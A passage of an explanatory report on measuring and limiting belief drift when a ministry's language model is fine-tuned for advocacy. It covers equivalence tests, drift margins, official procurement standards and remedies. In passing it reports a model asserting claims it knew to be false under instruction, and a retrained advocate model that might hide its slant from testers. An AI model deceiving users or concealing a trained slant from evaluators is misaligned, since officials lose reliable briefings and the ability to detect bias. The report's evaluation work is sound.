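A single limit for every question would be too loose for some and too strict for others. The limits in the table are invented examples of how the ministry might vary the limit by question.

| Kind of question | What to limit | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | New errors | 1% of answers |
| Forecasts | Lean towards either side, measured against outcomes | 5 percentage points |
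| Contested judgments | Drift from the original | 0.05, with an explanation for anything larger |
| Values | Changes that nobody at the ministry chose | 0.05, and a record of any priority the ministry sets |

Settled facts need the tightest limit on drift because moving away from a correct answer has no benefit. The limit applies only to new errors, since corrections are welcome.

Forecasts should change if the advocate has learned something from the ministry's catch records. A limit on drift alone would penalise this learning, so the ministry should limit the signed error instead.

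The ministry cannot score contested judgments, such as whether trawlers caused most of the fall in the cod stock, against a known outcome, so drift is the main thing it can measure. A large drift needs an explanation that an independent fisheries scientist would accept.

For values, the issue is who chose them. The ministry is entitled to decide that historic use should count for more than present need, and it can write this into the system prompt, where officials will see it. If training on speeches gives the model the same preference, the minister may mistake the model's advice for neutral advice.

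### What an average can hide

A small average drift can hide large drifts on important questions. Suppose the tester asks 200 questions, and the fine-tuned model drifts by 0.40 on five of them and not at all on the others. The average drift is 0.01, well within a margin of 0.05, but the five may include the tribunal's ruling and the cause of the cod decline. Drifts in opposite directions can also cancel, so the average can be zero even if the model has drifted a lot on every question.

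Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It therefore gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the error bars. An official who relies on individual answers would still notice the extra errors.

A low overall rate can mislead for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. The same models showed moderate bias on prompts written to be emotionally charged. If one in a thousand requests to the ministry's model concerns the tribunal, the model could get them all wrong and add only 0.1 percentage points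 to its overall error rate.

Before training begins, the ministry should therefore list the few claims that matter most and set a separate drift limit for each. It should also report the share of all questions on which the model's measured belief moved by more than, say, 0.10 in either direction.

Requiring a model to pass on every listed claim raises the chance of rejecting a stable model without raising the chance of accepting one that has drifted too far. If a stable model has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten claims, and the results are independent, its chance of passing on all ten is only 11%. A short list of claims, each tested with many wordings and training runs, is better than a long list tested with few.

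### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no drift and looks for evidence against this. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the drift is too large, and the model passes only if the evidence rules that out. The tester fixes a margin Δ in advance and compares it with the estimated drift d and its standard error SE. At the usual 5% level, the model passes if

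(Δ − d) / SE > 1.645 and (Δ + d) / SE > 1.645.

The first condition rules out a drift of Δ or more towards the ministry, and the second rules out the same drift towards the neighbour. Together they require the 90% confidence interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, to lie entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the tester allows a 5% chance of error at each end.

With a margin of 0.05, some invented results look like this:

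| Estimated drift | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.040 | −0.036 to 0.096 | No | No |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.055 | Yes | No |
| 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.014 to 0.046 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.006 to 0.026 | No | Yes |

The first three rows have the same estimate. With a standard error of 0.015, the interval extends just past 0.05, so the test fails to show equivalence. With a standard error of 0.010, the whole interval lies between zero and 0.05, so the drift is real but within the margin, and the ministry can accept it.

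The top row shows why a nonsignificant difference should not count as a pass. Its interval includes a drift of 0.09, almost twice the margin, and the difference is nonsignificant only because the test was imprecise. A ministry that treated such results as passes could get almost any model approved by asking fewer questions. An equivalence test removes the incentive to ask fewer questions, because a model can't pass if the standard error is above about 0.03, even with an estimated drift of zero.

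Failing to show equivalence doesn't prove that the drift is too large either. In the second row, the true drift could easily be 0.02. The ministry can run a larger test, but it shouldn't use the model for briefings in the meantime. It should plan that test in advance, because a tester who keeps adding questions until the model passes will eventually approve some models that should fail.

The tester can work out how precise the test needs to be before running it. With a margin of 0.05, a model with no drift has an 80% chance of passing if the standard error is about 0.017. If the fine-tuning recipe causes a true drift of 0.03, which is still acceptable, the same chance of passing requires a standard error of about 0.008 and more than four times as much data.

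With only a few training runs, the multiplier of 1.645 is too small, because the estimate of how much runs vary is itself uncertain. If most of the uncertainty comes from four runs of each of two recipes, the multiplier should be about 1.94. The interval in the third row then widens to 0.011–0.049, and the model only just passes.

### When the original model is wrong

All of this treats the original model as the standard, but the original may itself be biased or mistaken. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models' answers often favoured governments that control their press, so drift from such a model could be an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors', and a rule against any drift from the older models would have treated that reduction as a fault.

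A model can fail the drift test while becoming more accurate. Suppose 45% of the outcomes that favour the ministry happen. The original model gave them an average probability of 0.35, and the advocate gives them 0.44. The drift of 0.09 is well outside the margin, but the advocate's average is only 1 percentage point too low, while the original's was 10 points too low. A copy with no drift would have passed the test and kept underestimating the ministry's chances.

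Where outcomes or settled facts exist, the ministry should therefore score both models against them and give accuracy priority over drift. If the advocate's forecasts are more accurate for both sides' outcomes, the ministry has no reason to reject them because they changed. It should still check each subject separately, because the original model's bias and the bias from one-sided training can cancel out on one set of questions but not on another.

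This doesn't help with the cause of the cod decline, where the ministry will be tempted to call every drift towards its own side a correction. The opposite-side model is a useful check if both models trained on the same catch records. If the records support the ministry, the opposite-side model should also have moved some way towards the ministry's position. If the two models moved in opposite directions, the arguments probably influenced them more than the records did. The check is imperfect because texts that argue opposite cases tend to emphasise different records.

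The ministry could also ask a panel of fisheries scientists from outside both states for a range of reasonable probabilities. If the panel says 0.30 to 0.50, a drift from 0.40 to 0.48 is easier to defend than one from 0.40 to 0.55. Without such support, it seems safest to treat drift towards the side the training favoured as slant.

### What official standards require

None of the official standards closest to the ministry's problem sets a numerical limit on drift.

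*Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015) sets the rules for reports by US intelligence analysts. The rules come close to describing what a minister needs from a briefing, although they concern human analysis rather than changes in a model. Analysts must not shape an assessment to advocate a policy. They must consider alternative explanations, acknowledge contrary information and say how a major judgment differs from earlier ones. Under a similar rule, a briefing from the ministry's advocate would have to include a note that the original model gave a different answer, and why.

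The standards use percentages only to define words. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, and "likely" 55 to 80%. A drift from 43% to 46% would therefore change the wording of a briefing, while a drift from 56% to 79% would not. The ministry could use these bands to find small drifts that a reader would notice, but the bands are too wide to serve as limits on drift.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told US federal agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models. These rules apply no matter how an agency later modifies the model, so they would seem to cover an agency that bought a model and trained it for advocacy. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow the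 rules there too.

The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. This is close to the distinction between advocate mode and neutral mode, because the principle seems to allow a speech written on request but not a deliberate slant that the user can't see. If a slant spread to briefings by accident, the truthfulness principle would probably be more relevant.

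The "minimum" and "enhanced" thresholds in Vought's guidance are lists of information for agencies to request, not scores for a model to reach. The minimum list includes a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and evaluation. The enhanced list includes any fine-tuning by a vendor that didn't develop the model, and the results of bias tests. Agencies that develop their own models should document how they trained and evaluated them, and whether they repeat the evaluations.

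The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, issued a contract clause for language models with an effective date of 19 October 2026 (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must notify the government within seven days of a material change that materially increases bias or makes outputs less truthful. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. The provisions Will describes don't define "material" numerically, so a contractor whose model had drifted by 0.05 would have to judge whether to report it.

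An earlier draft relied on "unbiased AI principles", which the US privacy group EPIC and three other organisations criticised as ill-defined (EPIC, 2026). The final clause mostly dropped the term and calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. Contractors may find this easier to accept, but it gives testers no threshold for acceptable drift.

Laboratories publish bias scores without setting a minimum acceptable score. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political positions. A model scores well if it answers both prompts in a pair with similar depth and quality. Of the six models tested, all since superseded, four scored between 94 and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic called the differences among the top four very small. The company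 also noted that results can vary between runs by more than the confidence intervals suggest, and that researchers have no agreed definition of political bias.

The ministry would need to adapt such a test. Many of the prompts ask for persuasive writing, so a low score could just mean that the advocacy training had worked. A model could also score well by writing equally good speeches for both sides, while still telling the minister that the trawlers were certainly to blame.

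OpenAI's test scores answers to about 500 prompts for bias, from 0 to 1. Even the reference answers, which its staff wrote to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero, so a limit of zero would fail them. If the ministry uses a judge model in this way, it should first score some briefings that it considers fair and use those scores to set its limit.

Published honesty results don't establish a limit on acceptable drift either. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and disclosed that it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The model more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. A developer of general-purpose models may reasonably weigh such a decline against improvements elsewhere, but a ministry that wants confidential assessments has much less reason to accept it.

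The ministry must therefore set its own numerical limits, preferably before it trains the advocate. The press office shouldn't choose them, because it has an interest in approving the model. The US intelligence community has an independent ombuds who handles analysts' concerns about bias and politicisation. An official with similar independence could set the limits and decide whether the advocate has met them.

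### After a failed test

If the advocate fails, the ministry can retrain it, restrict its use, or keep a separate model without advocacy training for assessments.

Retraining is worthwhile if the ministry needs one model for both speeches and briefings. Retraining should start from the saved original, because further training of the advocacy model might only teach it to stop repeating the press line. The new training data could place the speeches in chats that tell the model to play a role, and add sober briefings without that instruction. If the test found general damage instead of slant, a lower learning rate or a shorter run may be enough.

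Every new version needs fresh test questions, or the ministry will choose the recipe that happens to suit the old ones. Repeated attempts also increase the risk that a version passes by chance. If a model's true drift is exactly at the margin, it has up to a 5% chance of passing each test. With five such versions and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is as high as 23%.

Restricting use is quicker. The ministry can limit the advocate to speeches, letters and replies to journalists, and block it from the system that officials use for briefings. A written rule without the block would be weaker, because someone in a hurry will ask whichever model is already open. Someone still has to check the facts in the permitted uses, because an advocate that has come to believe the claim about the trawlers may state it in a letter to the tribunal more confidently than the evidence allows.

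If the ministry uses the original model for assessments, it avoids drift from advocacy training, because the original's weights haven't changed. This takes little extra work, since the ministry already needs a saved copy for the test. The original still has whatever biases it started with, and it wasn't trained on the ministry's files. Officials can paste files into its prompt, but partisan files may slant its answers, so catch tables and survey reports are safer than white papers. If the files are too long for the prompt, the ministry could train another copy on the records alone and test it in the same way.

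For most ministries, the separate model is probably the best choice, together with technical restrictions on the advocate. The separate model can also review the advocate's drafts and flag claims it rates as doubtful. Retraining makes more sense when the ministry can afford only one model, or when the advocate's forecasts have become more accurate and only its direct answers are slanted, because going back to the original would lose the improvement in forecasting. Whichever the ministry chooses, each briefing should name the model that wrote it, so that the minister knows whether an answer came from the advocate.
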